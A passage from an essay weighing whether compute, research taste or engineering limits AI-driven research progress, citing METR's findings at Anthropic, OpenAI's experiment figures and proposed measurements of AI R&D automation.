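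METR's findings at Anthropic are the best evidence on the other side. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR as seeing no evidence that limits on training compute, experiment compute, algorithms or data would significantly hold back progress over the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the finding. The finding covers one year at a company with a great deal of compute, so a university group could run short of compute much sooner.

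Better methods can also get more out of the same compute, as they did in the NanoGPT speedrun. But its contestants put far more effort into one small model than researchers put into most experiments.

Good taste matters more when compute is scarce. In the example above, the team can run only a tenth of the proposed experiments, so someone has to choose which ones. With ten times as many GPUs, it could run them all and choose based on the results. A company with poor taste therefore needs more compute to make the same progress.

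### Measurements that could settle the dispute

The three positions imply different effects from better agents. If engineering is the limit, the same people and GPUs should produce more improvements. If taste is the limit, teams should run more experiments without finding many more changes worth keeping. If compute is the limit, the main effect should be a longer queue for GPUs.

OpenAI's published figures can't separate these cases. Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown considerably. Two more useful figures would be the number of changes that went into a final model per thousand experiments and the time each experiment waited for a machine.

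*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI automates in practice. One measure it proposes is the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. That share should rise if agents are replacing people, but it would also rise if GPUs became more expensive.

Outsiders can't collect most of these numbers themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says the public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR got a much closer look at Anthropic's research than public data allows, but METR and Anthropic were both still very uncertain about how to interpret what METR found.
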